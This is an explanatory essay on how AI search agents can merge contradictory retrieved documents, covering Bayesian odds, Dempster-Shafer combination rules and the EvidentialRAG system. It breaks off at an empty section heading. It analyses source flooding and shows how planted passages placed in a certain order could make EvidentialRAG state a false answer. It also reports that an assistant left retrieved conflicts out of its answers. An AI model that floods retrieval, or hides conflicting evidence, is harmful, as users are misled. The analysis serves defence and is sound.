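# How AI agents should combine sharply contradictory evidence from multiple sources

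## What it means for an agent's sources to contradict each other

Combining evidence means turning several reports about one question into a single answer, or into a degree of confidence in each possible answer. Courts do this with witnesses, historians with chronicles, and now many AI systems with the documents they read before answering a question. Almost any method works when the documents agree, but the choice of method can decide the answer when they flatly contradict each other.

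In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages that look relevant to the user's question, usually once and from a fixed collection, and a language model writes the answer from them. A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for and read before it answers. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a search returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and the agent fetches some of the pages in full. The agent repeats this until it stops and writes its answer from what it has gathered. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of retrieval rounds in one long research task at tens to hundreds.

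Nobody curates the web pages an agent draws on. Anyone can publish, and search companies decide the ranking. What the agent has already read also shapes its next query, as Luo and colleagues point out, so an early page can bias everything the agent reads afterward. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, is meant to imitate the open web, where original records sit alongside redundant summaries, outdated reports and speculation. Most systems leave the model to judge which of these to believe.

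Search results can contradict each other even on unambiguous factual questions. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) used questions that an earlier dataset had marked as unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. Annotators worked out the answer from each result separately, and a question counted as conflicting if two results led to different answers. About 25% of the questions were conflicting. These had 2.47 different answers on average, and at least half the results supported a single answer in only 29% of them. The 25% figure is rough, because when one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement with the annotators on whether a conflict existed was only 0.615, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

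Careful editing reduces contradictions but doesn't eliminate them. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia, used an agent to look for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and checked its findings by hand. They confirmed contradictions for 23 of the facts, or 3.3%. The agent may have missed some, so the true rate could be higher.

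### Claims, documents and sources

A claim is a statement that answers the agent's question. A document is a page or passage that the agent reads. A source is whoever is responsible for the claim, such as the reporter who made the phone calls or the statistical office that did the count. Two documents conflict when they support answers to the same question that cannot both be true.

The number of documents an agent has is a poor guide to the number of sources behind them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The real share is higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out the matches for many copies. Of 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 were the same news-agency story,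 40 came from papers with a common owner, 22 were syndicated material, 8 reproduced the same press release, and 27 were false matches caused by things like shared login pages. Such reprinting is not dishonest, and journalists routinely treat the reprints as one source, but a program that counts web addresses will count each one separately.

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 logged runs of Tencent's Yuanbao assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check of the final answer. In 33.2% of the runs, the assistant cited several URLs that led back to the same origin. In another 12.5%, it retrieved conflicting documents but didn't mention the conflict in its answer. An assistant can evidently get the answer right while mishandling its evidence, so scoring only the answer will miss these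 problems.

### Why documents disagree

Some contradictions disappear when the agent reads further. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "When did Toyota first come?" that returned snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles were about different things, such as separate divisions of the company and the release of its first cars. The paper treats answers as conflicting only if one person could not reasonably accept them all at once. One person could accept all three Toyota dates, so the agent should combine them in its answer.

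Other sources disagree because they were written at different times. When Cattan and colleagues retrieved pages on how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage, the pages gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. In such cases the agent should prefer the newest figure, and it may mention that older ones still circulate.

Sources can also seem to contradict each other because the question has two meanings. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) uses the example of the capital of Georgia, which is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. Sources that give different answers may all be correct, so the agent should give both answers and say which Georgia each refers to.

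Sources can also contradict each other because one of them contains an honest mistake. Semnani and colleagues found a Wikipedia table that dates the dukedom of Châtellerault to 1492. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title in 1515 and was born in 1492, so someone seems to have mixed up the two dates. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7% of the inconsistencies in their dataset, and 42% of those were off by exactly one. The agent should discard the wrong figure, ideally after checking a source closer to the original record.

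Sometimes experts disagree. Cattan and colleagues, for example, retrieved pages on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. One cited small human studies in which patients lost weight and needed less insulin, while another advised people with diabetes against the diet. More reading won't settle this question, so the agent should describe the dispute neutrally and say who holds which view.

The last cause is fabrication. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad et al., 2025) illustrates it with three documents that give different birth years for Michael Jordan. One gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for the professor Michael I. Jordan. The third gives 1998, a false year that the researchers inserted. A good answer includes the first two years and leaves out 1998.

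An agent needs some idea of why its sources contradict each other before it can respond well. If one source invented a birth year, reporting "both sides" gives the false year equal weight. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, which is both a country and a US state, always choosing the best-supported answer will give some users the wrong capital. Preferring the newest page works when a count of countries has changed, but not when someone published a false claim this morning. The agent has to infer the cause from the documents, which is hard. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this task, and the best one identified the cause correctly for about 70% of queries.

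Cattan and colleagues class both honest error and fabrication as misinformation. That is reasonable for a single false page, since the agent should disregard it either way. The difference matters a great deal when there are many pages, because people who make mistakes separately tend to make different ones, whereas a fabricator can repeat the same falsehood as often as the budget allows. Cattan and colleagues' annotators found only five cases of misinformation among 458 queries, and the researchers suggest that search engines already keep most of it out of the top results. I don't find that low count very reassuring for questions where people could gain money or political advantage by deceiving others.

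The queries came from existing question sets, and hardly anyone has a reason to plant misleading pages about them. Annotators could also label only the falsehoods they recognised.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and independence

Probability theory has a standard way to weigh conflicting reports, and it works most simply in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule that connects them:

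odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a factory opened in either 1931 or 1932 and nothing favours either year, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A source that is right 80% of the time says 1931. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds of 1931 become 4 to 1. A second source, right 75% of the time, says 1932. Its likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of 1932, so the odds of 1931 fall to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. If a third source, as good as the second, also says 1932, the odds of 1931 fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and 1932 becomes the more likely year.

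The last step holds only if the third source is independent of the second. Two sources are independent if, once you know whether a claim is true, one source's report doesn't help you predict the other's. For two reports E₁ and E₂ of a claim A, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* writes this as P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A) = P(E₂ | ¬A). An automatic reprint of the second source isn't independent, because once the second source has published, the reprint will appear whether or not the factory opened in 1932. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds of 1931 should stay at 4/3. So whether the three documents favour 1931 or 1932 depends on whether the third is a reprint of the second, which the documents may not mention.

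Sources can lose their independence without copying each other. Metales and colleagues use the word "collusion" for outlets that coordinate on a false claim but don't copy each other's text. Comparing the outlets' wording provides little evidence of this coordination.

When sources are independent, their agreement can be strong evidence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that even rather unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently, because a false witness could have told any of a huge number of other stories. The argument is weaker when only two answers are possible, since two people who are both wrong must then agree. It also requires each witness's report to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A report that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the ratios of a thousand such reports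 still gives 1.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, with even prior odds. One careful source gives A, and some ordinary pages give B. The careful source gives the true answer with probability 0.95, whichever answer that is, and each ordinary page does so with probability 0.6. The careful source therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of A, and each ordinary page, taken alone, has a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favour of B. How many pages it takes to outweigh the careful source depends on whether their authors researched the question separately, copied one another, or are all the same person. On the real web, the agent also isn't told how reliable each source is.

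### Two demands that pull against each other

A method for combining evidence should not favor an answer just because someone has planted many pages supporting it. If one person wrote all the pages supporting B, another fifty from the same person should not make the agent more confident in B. The method should also not discard a genuine minority view as noise. The careful source in the example is outnumbered, and so is the one document about Professor Jordan when most pages are about the basketball player.

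Each demand is easy to meet alone. Following the majority lets an agent ignore an occasional stray page, but it fails both demands as soon as somebody floods the pool of sources. Trusting only a short list of established publishers stops most floods, but it also excludes every correct source outside the list. Giving each distinct answer the same weight, however many pages support it, protects the minority and makes flooding pointless. But then fifty honest, separate confirmations count for no more than one, and a single crank's answer weighs as much as theirs. In the Jordan example, one document supports 1956 and one supports 1998, so counting documents cannot separate the minority answer from the invented one.

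Voting theory has an exact version of this conflict. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) asks which rules give nobody a reason to vote more than once under false names, or to stay away. Very few rules that treat all the options alike qualify. With two options, such a rule can follow the votes only when they are unanimous, and otherwise it must flip a fair coin. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) points out that this means a coin flip even at 100 votes to 1. The rule is safe against floods of false votes because it ignores the size of the majority, but this also means that one dissenting vote, sincere or planted, can turn an otherwise unanimous result into a coin flip.

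The result changes if extra votes cost something. Let c be the cost of one additional vote, as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Wagman and Conitzer show that when both options have some votes, the best safe rule picks the leading one with probability ½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. With c = 0.15, a result of 5 to 2 gives the leader a 95% chance. As the number of voters grows, the probability that this rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1. This result assumes that cheats act alone. If a group can share the cost of fake votes, the rule has to be more cautious. In large electorates, it then goes against the majority at least 40% of the time when c = 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of voters prefer one option.

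The theorem fits evidence imperfectly, because it assumes voters who want their side to win, which describes a flooder better than an honest source, and because the side with a real majority may still be wrong. Still, it limits how well an agent can do by only counting pages, since a language model can write a page for almost no money, which puts c close to zero. An agent that reads the pages has more information than the voting rule, because a vote in the theorem carries no name or history, while a document usually has a publisher, a date and some account of where its claim came from. A flooder can fake those too, but faking a credible history generally costs more than putting up another page.

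## Dempster's rule when sources conflict, and the rules proposed to replace it

A likelihood ratio is a single number, so it doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent that gives 1931 and 1932 equal odds may have found strong evidence for both years, or none for either. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases by letting an agent leave part of its belief uncommitted. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the groundwork in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer built the full theory in a 1976 book. Engineers have long used it to merge sensor readings, and some designers of RAG systems now use it to merge documents. The theory's standard rule for combining evidence, Dempster's rule, can give strange results when sources conflict, and researchers have argued since 1979 about why.

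### Mass functions and Dempster's rule

*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes a system that failed because of one of three components. An expert who knows only about component A puts the chance that A was responsible at 0.3. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a conventional analysis might split the other 0.7 equally between B and C, giving each a very precise probability of 0.35 even though the expert knows nothing about either.

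Dempster-Shafer theory starts from a frame, which is a list of possible answers of which exactly one is true. The usual symbol for the frame is Θ. A mass function m divides one unit of belief among sets of answers from the frame, with nothing on the empty set:

m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(X) = 1

Mass on a single answer supports that answer. Mass on a larger set supports the claim that the truth is in the set, without favouring any member. Mass on the whole frame means "don't know". The expert can therefore put 0.3 on {A} and leave 0.7 on {A, B, C}.

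The belief in a set is the total mass on that set and its subsets, and its plausibility is the total mass on all sets that overlap it. Component A has belief 0.3 and plausibility 1, while B has belief 0 and plausibility 0.7. Many users of the theory interpret belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability.

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions. Suppose one page says the factory opened in 1931, and the agent puts 0.6 on 1931 and 0.4 on "don't know". Another page says 1932, and the agent puts 0.5 on 1932 and 0.5 on "don't know". The rule multiplies each mass from the first page by each mass from the second and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common:

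- 1931 and "don't know" have 1931 in common, which gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
- "Don't know" and 1932 have 1932 in common, which gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
- "Don't know" on both sides stays "don't know", with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
- 1931 and 1932 have nothing in common, so their product, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, is conflict.

The total of all the products with nothing in common is the conflict mass, K. Dempster's rule deletes it and divides everything else by 1 − K, so that the masses add up to 1 again:

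K = Σ m₁(X) m₂(Y), over all pairs where X ∩ Y = ∅

m(Z) = Σ m₁(X) m₂(Y) / (1 − K), over all pairs where X ∩ Y = Z

Here 1 − K is 0.7, so 1931 ends up with about 0.43, and 1932 and "don't know" with about 0.29 each.

The rule has some attractive properties. The order of the sources makes no difference, and a source that provides no evidence leaves the result unchanged. Belief increases when sources agree. Two pages that each assign 0.6 to 1931 together assign it 0.84, since only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 stays uncommitted. The rule assumes that the sources are reliable and independent, so a copied page would wrongly raise the belief as much as an independent one.

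### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour. The second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. Neither leaves anything on "don't know". The four products are:

| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
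|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis (0.99) | conflict, 0.9801 | conflict, 0.0099 |
| First doctor: tumour (0.01) | conflict, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

The conflict between the two doctors, K, is 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards this conflicting mass and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001. The tumour therefore gets a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

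The result would still be 1 if each doctor had given the tumour 0.3, or one in a million, because it depends on the zeros. The first doctor puts no mass on concussion or on any set that includes it, so nothing the second doctor reports can give concussion any support. A source that gives an answer zero plausibility rules it out permanently, however many other sources support it. The same happens in ordinary probability when somebody assigns an answer a probability of zero. If an agent left no mass on "don't know", anyone who can publish a page could rule out an answer in this way.

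### Whether the model or the rule is at fault

Rolf Haenni defended the rule in *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?* (Haenni, 2002), a comment on a proposal for managing conflict differently, and returned to Zadeh's example in 2005. Haenni argued that the example models the doctors badly, because assigning zero to concussion assumes that the first doctor cannot be wrong to exclude it, and real doctors can be wrong.

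The theory already allows for mistakes through discounting. If a source is reliable with probability r, the agent multiplies all its masses by r and assigns 1 − r to "don't know". With r = 0.9, the first doctor has 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 on "don't know". The second doctor has the same figures with concussion in place of meningitis. Dempster's rule then gives about 0.47 to meningitis, 0.47 to concussion, 0.01 to a tumour and 0.05 to "don't know", which is a sensible summary of the two opinions.

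This result holds even when the doctors are very reliable. The tumour gets 0.015 at r = 0.99 and 0.06 at r = 0.999. It matches the other two diseases only at about r = 0.9999, where all three get roughly a third. A tumour is also a more reasonable conclusion than it first appears when the doctors are wrong less than once in ten thousand cases. If neither doctor ever wrongly excludes a disease, the patient must have the one that neither excluded.

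Haenni's reply still requires someone to choose r, and the choice affects the result. At r = 0.5, "don't know" gets a third of the belief instead of a twentieth. An agent on the open web has little basis for choosing r.

Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, blame the rule. They give an example in which the problem does not depend on strong conflict. The frame is {A, B, C}. One source puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B}. Another puts 0.8 on C, 0.1 on {A, B} and 0.1 on the whole frame. The conflict, K, is 0.8, and Dempster's rule returns 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B}, which is what the first source reported. If the second source instead puts 0.1 on C, 0.5 on {A, B} and 0.4 on the whole frame, K falls to 0.1 but the result is the same. The second source has no effect in either case. Tchamova and Dezert call this "dictatorial power" and show that it holds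 for a whole family of such numbers.

The example shows that a low K does not guarantee safety. But the problem has the same cause as in Zadeh's example, which is that a source gives a hypothesis zero plausibility. Here the first source does this to C. Discounting helps here too. In the version with K = 0.8, C gets 0.04 if the agent considers the first source 99% reliable, and 0.29 at 90%. Tchamova and Dezert anticipate the reply that C is impossible if one trusts the first source, and answer that the source has only partial knowledge and cannot exclude C absolutely. That is a good reason not to give C zero plausibility, which is close to what Haenni recommends.

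They also present a theorem that the whole theory "is wrong". Its proof relies on the case where K = 1 and the rule would divide by zero. But that case shows only that two sources cannot both be infallible if they rule out each other's answers, and it never arises if an agent discounts either source. *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Dezert, Wang and Tchamova, 2012) argues more moderately that the theory suits only certain situations, which researchers still need to identify clearly.

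Dezert, Tchamova and Han (2015), in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tried to settle the question with a physical experiment. Their "Z-box" is a circuit in which two branches can power the same three lamps, A, B and C. Each branch is treated as a source of evidence about which lamp shines brightest, and each lamp's share of the current stands for the mass on that lamp. The first branch alone sends 32.5 milliamps through lamp A, none through B and 3.6 through C, which gives masses of about 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The second branch alone gives the same masses with A and B swapped. These masses follow the same pattern as the two doctors' in Zadeh's example, with slightly less extreme numbers, so Dempster's rule gives lamp C a belief of 1.

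With both branches on, a circuit simulator gave 32.5 milliamps each through A and B and 6.9 through C, or shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. These shares match a simple average of the two sources. Dezert and colleagues conclude that nature does not follow Dempster's rule.

The circuit is weak evidence against Dempster's rule. It computes an average because its builders wired both branches to shared lamps, where currents add up. The two branches also don't contradict each other. Lamp A is brightest when only the first branch is on, and lamp B when only the second is on, so each branch is correct for a different situation, just as the three Toyota dates were correct for different events. The doctors, by contrast, disagree about one patient with one disease. A fair test would need many cases with known answers and sources that are sometimes wrong about them.

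Haenni's argument is stronger. An agent can avoid the veto by discounting each document so that none excludes an answer completely. But discounting does not stop several planted pages from outweighing a genuine one. If one genuine page supports A with a mass of 0.9 and two planted pages each support B with a mass of 0.9, Dempster's rule gives B about 0.91.

### Other places to put the conflict

Many researchers prefer to replace the rule. Most of the replacements multiply the sources' masses in the same way but differ in where they assign K, the conflicting mass. The table shows the results several of them give for Zadeh's original figures.

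| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Mass elsewhere | Associative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | yes |
| Dempster, with r = 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 on "don't know" | yes |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "don't know" | no |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set | yes |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion"; 0.0099 on each pair that includes the tumour | no |
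| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | none | no |
| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | none | no |

Yager's rule moves all of K to "don't know", on the principle that conflicting sources make the result unreliable. This removes the false certainty but loses the fact that the doctors disagree about meningitis and concussion in particular. An agent that had to name one disease would still name the tumour, which has belief 0.0001 and plausibility 1, against 0 and 0.9999 for each of the other diseases.

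Smets's rule leaves the mass K on the empty set. This can be read as a sign that the true answer may be missing from the frame, for instance because the patient has a fourth disease. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, derive the rule from the principle that one should commit to no more than the evidence requires, and few of its rivals have a comparable justification. However, Smets's standard method for making decisions divides by 1 − K, so the tumour again gets a probability of 1.

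Dubois and Prade assume that when two sources conflict, one of them is right. Their rule assigns each conflicting product to the union of the two answers. This gives a belief of 0.98 that the patient has meningitis or concussion, and a plausibility of only 0.02 for the tumour. Of all the rules, this one describes the disagreement best, because its result shows which answers are in dispute without choosing between them. However, the rule loses precision if each new source supports a different answer, because the unions soon cover most of the frame.

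PCR5, the fifth in a series of "proportional conflict redistribution" rules, returns each piece of conflict to the answers that caused it, in proportion to the masses they contributed. For an answer X, each conflicting answer Y adds

m₁(X)² m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)² m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y))

In Zadeh's example, PCR5 splits the 0.9801 of conflict between meningitis and concussion equally, because each diagnosis was given 0.99. It splits the 0.0099 of conflict between meningitis and the tumour 99 to 1 in favour of meningitis. In Tchamova and Dezert's example with K = 0.8, PCR5 gives C about 0.49, so the second source affects the result. But in Zadeh's example the rule assigns almost all the belief to two diseases and none to "don't know". That result looks much like one doctor being unable to decide between meningitis and concussion, which is a different situation from two confident doctors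 contradicting each other. In *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, Smarandache and Dezert propose PCR5 but concede that "any fusion combination rule is at some degree ad-hoc."

Averaging prevents a source from vetoing a hypothesis by giving it zero, because the average of zero and a positive number is positive. A plain average gives meningitis and concussion 0.495 each and the tumour 0.01. In 2000, Catherine Murphy proposed using Dempster's rule to combine this average with itself n − 1 times for n sources, so that agreement still strengthens belief. Each of n pages has a weight of 1/n in the average, so someone who floods the evidence with pages gains weight with each one.

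### Why the order of documents matters

A rule is associative if it gives the same result however the sources are grouped. This matters a lot for a search agent, which reads pages one at a time and can't know which it will find next. Smarandache and Dezert note that Dempster's and Smets's rules are associative, while those of Yager and of Dubois and Prade are not.

When an agent applies Yager's rule after every page, the order of the pages can change the result a lot. Suppose two pages each put 0.9 on A and one puts 0.9 on B. If the agent reads both A pages first, the B page moves most of the belief to "don't know", which ends with 0.89, while A ends with 0.10. If it reads the B page between the two A pages, A ends with 0.83 and "don't know" with 0.16. The last page read therefore has far too much influence.

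Smarandache and Dezert's remedy is for the agent to store the raw products, including K, combine each new page with them, and redistribute the conflict only when it needs a result. Yager's rule then assigns 0.89 to "don't know", whichever order the pages are combined in.

Used this way, Yager's rule also resists flooding. If one genuine page puts 0.9 on A, belief in B cannot exceed 0.1, however many planted pages support B, because the genuine page leaves only 0.1 uncommitted. But the same property lets one planted page that puts 0.9 on B keep belief in A at or below 0.1, even if a hundred genuine pages support A. Conitzer's coin-flip voting rule has the same drawback.

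K becomes misleading as the number of documents grows. Suppose twenty documents all assign 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. They agree perfectly, but their combined K is 0.88 because K sums the products for every combination in which some documents support A and others support B. An agent that treated a high K as a sign of disagreement would wrongly conclude that these documents conflict. Comparing documents in pairs helps, but even two identical documents have a K of 0.5 if each assigns 0.5 to A and 0.5 to B.

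*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and colleagues, 2025) recommends possibility theory, which gives each answer a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. When two sources differ, the paper's rule keeps the smaller value. The paper reports that meningitis and concussion both stay fully possible and the tumour gets 0.01, but the rule doesn't produce that result. The first doctor gives meningitis a possibility of 1 and the second gives it 0, so the rule gives it 0. Concussion also gets 0, because the first doctor considers it impossible. That leaves the tumour as the only possible disease, as it is under Dempster's rule.

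### EvidentialRAG

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) applies these ideas to retrieved documents. The system adds a stage between retrieval and the final answer to measure how much the documents conflict.

The system first retrieves five passages. A small language model extracts any answer to the question from each passage and gives each candidate answer an evidence score of zero or more. The system merges different wordings of one answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", so that they don't count as a conflict.

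The scores then become masses by way of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. It is broad when there is little evidence and narrow when there is a lot. With M candidate answers and a score of eⱼ for answer j, the formulas are:

S = M + Σ eⱼ

mass on answer j = eⱼ / S

mass on "don't know" = M / S

If there are two candidates and a passage scores 18 for A and 0 for B, S is 20, so A gets 0.9 and "don't know" gets 0.1. If the passage scored only 2 for A, A and "don't know" would each get 0.5. An irrelevant passage scores 0 for both candidates, so all its mass goes to "don't know".

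Since M/S is never zero, every passage leaves some mass uncommitted, and Zadeh's exact figures cannot occur. This acts as a built-in discount, but its size depends on how strongly the passage supports an answer, not on who published it. A page that introduces a new candidate also increases M, which weakens every other passage. With five candidates, a score of 18 gives a mass of 0.78.

Next, the system fuses the passages one at a time. Call the product of the two "don't know" masses h. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the conflict becomes uncertainty:

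new mass on "don't know" = h + λK

The system assigns a fraction λ of the conflicting mass K to "don't know" and divides the rest among the candidate answers in proportion to their support outside the conflict. With λ = 1 this is Yager's rule. Hossain and colleagues use 0.6. Suppose one passage puts 0.9 on A, another puts 0.9 on B, and each leaves 0.1 on "don't know". Then K is 0.81, and h, the mass on "don't know" before the conflict is reassigned, is 0.01. With λ = 0.6, "don't know" gets 0.496 and each answer gets 0.252.

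The system answers directly if the final "don't know" mass is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if it is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, and abstains if it is 0.65 or higher.

#### What the tests found

The main test used the ambiguous questions in CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark. The retrieved evidence for these questions was deliberately unreliable or contradictory. A response counted as a hallucination if it made at least one statement that the evidence and the reference answer contradicted or did not support. It counted as resolving the conflict if it acknowledged the disagreement, summarised the competing claims and avoided overconfidence. The strongest competitor was Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of retrieved passages and takes corrective action when it looks poor.

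| System | Hallucination | Conflict resolution | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Self-RAG, which critiques its own output | 52.1% | 28.4% | 18.4% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

The extra caution did little harm on other questions. On CRAG's standard questions, 53.8% of EvidentialRAG's answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 54.1% for Corrective RAG. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions without contradictory evidence, EvidentialRAG abstained on 5.2% of questions and Corrective RAG on 12.5%.

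EvidentialRAG's headline figures, 34.8% for hallucination and 51.2% for conflict resolution, are estimates. A language model judged all the responses and produced initial figures of 33.1% and 52.5%. Human annotators then checked 200 responses from all the systems and datasets, and Hossain and colleagues used the differences to adjust EvidentialRAG's figures but not its competitors'. The adjustments make EvidentialRAG look slightly worse, so they don't create its lead. But the model and the annotators disagreed on roughly one label in ten, which for a sample of 200 gives each adjustment a standard error of about two percentage points, more than the adjustment itself. The audit is therefore better evidence that the lead is substantial than of its exact size.

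It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the fusion rule. Hallucination rose to 47.2% when the researchers removed the conflict-preserving fusion, and to 54.1% when they forced the system to answer every question by removing the routing. The conflict-resolution score also favours any system with a special instruction to describe disagreements. A useful comparison would be a much simpler system without mass functions that gives this instruction whenever two passages support different answers.

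The tests of λ give some support to preserving conflict. The hallucination rate was 45.6% with Dempster's rule, 34.8% with λ = 0.6 and 35.2% with λ = 1, and the paper treats the two λ results as comparable. It is hard to explain why Dempster's rule resolved only 31.2% of conflicts, against 38.4% for λ = 0. The "don't know" mass is h at λ = 0, while Dempster's rule raises it to h/(1 − K), so Dempster's rule should trigger the cautious responses at least as often.

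Raising the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80 cut abstention to 28.4%. Hallucination also fell, to 32.1%, which is surprising because a system that answers more often should make more unsupported statements. The researchers used Llama 3 models from 2024, and stronger models may gain less from the added stage.

EvidentialRAG fuses passages one at a time, so its result also depends on their order. Suppose two passages each assign 0.9 to A and a third assigns 0.9 to B. If the B passage comes last, "don't know" ends with 0.54 and the system reports a disagreement. If it comes second, "don't know" ends with 0.19 and the system answers A without mentioning B.

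An attacker who floods the system with planted passages could exploit this. Suppose four of the five passages are planted and put 0.9 on B, while the only genuine one puts 0.9 on A. The system reports a disagreement only if the genuine passage comes last. In any other position, "don't know" ends below 0.06 and the system gives B as a direct answer. Storing the raw products until the end would remove the effect of order, and the system would then always report a disagreement. It would also report one if four passages were genuine and one was planted, because Hossain and colleagues treat all passages as equally reliable and leave the credibility of sources to future work.

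## Combining conflicting probabilities and measurements

Ordinary probability has the same two problems with conflicting sources as Dempster's rule. One source can rule out an answer regardless of what the others report, and rescaling can hide how badly the sources disagree. The standard formula for averaging measurements can also hide disagreement. The remedies scientists have tried also apply to an agent that finds two different figures for one quantity.

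### Averaging and multiplying probabilities

Statisticians call a rule for merging several sources' probabilities an opinion pool. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, wrote the classic review of the subject. The two best-known pools are the linear pool, a weighted average, and the logarithmic pool, a weighted product. If source i gives answer x the probability pᵢ(x), and the sources' weights wᵢ add up to 1, the formulas are:

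linear pool: p(x) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(x)

logarithmic pool: p(x) = c × Π pᵢ(x)^wᵢ

The constant c rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A third option, the product rule, multiplies the probabilities without weights and then rescales.

For Zadeh's two doctors, the linear pool with equal weights averages their probabilities and leaves the tumour at 1%. The logarithmic pool and the product rule give the tumour 100%, as Dempster's rule does, because multiplying by zero eliminates any diagnosis that either doctor considers impossible.

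The veto can be useful when probabilities express preferences. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool, because members of a group cannot block an outcome they detest. The veto is dangerous when combining evidence, so designers of multiplying rules often require every probability to be above zero, as *Distributed Bayesian Filtering using Logarithmic Opinion Pool for Dynamic Sensor Networks* (2017) does. But the result then depends heavily on which small number replaces the zero. The table shows the tumour's probability for several choices.

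| Probability in place of each zero | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 1% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 33% | 34% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 14% | 5% |

Hardly anyone can tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million by judgment, yet under the product rule, replacing the first with the second raises the probability of a tumour from 5% to 98%.

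Low probabilities are sometimes informative, though. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which a monster is under one of three beds. One expert assigns 0.04% to Bed 1 and splits the rest equally between the other two, and another expert does the same with Bed 2. The linear pool gives Bed 3 only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%. The logarithmic pool's answer is better if each expert has looked under the bed they rated unlikely and found nothing. Neyman notes that the logarithmic pool also tends to beat the linear pool on real forecasts. The example differs from Zadeh's mainly in how much reason there is to trust the near-zero probabilities.

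### Which rule fits which sources

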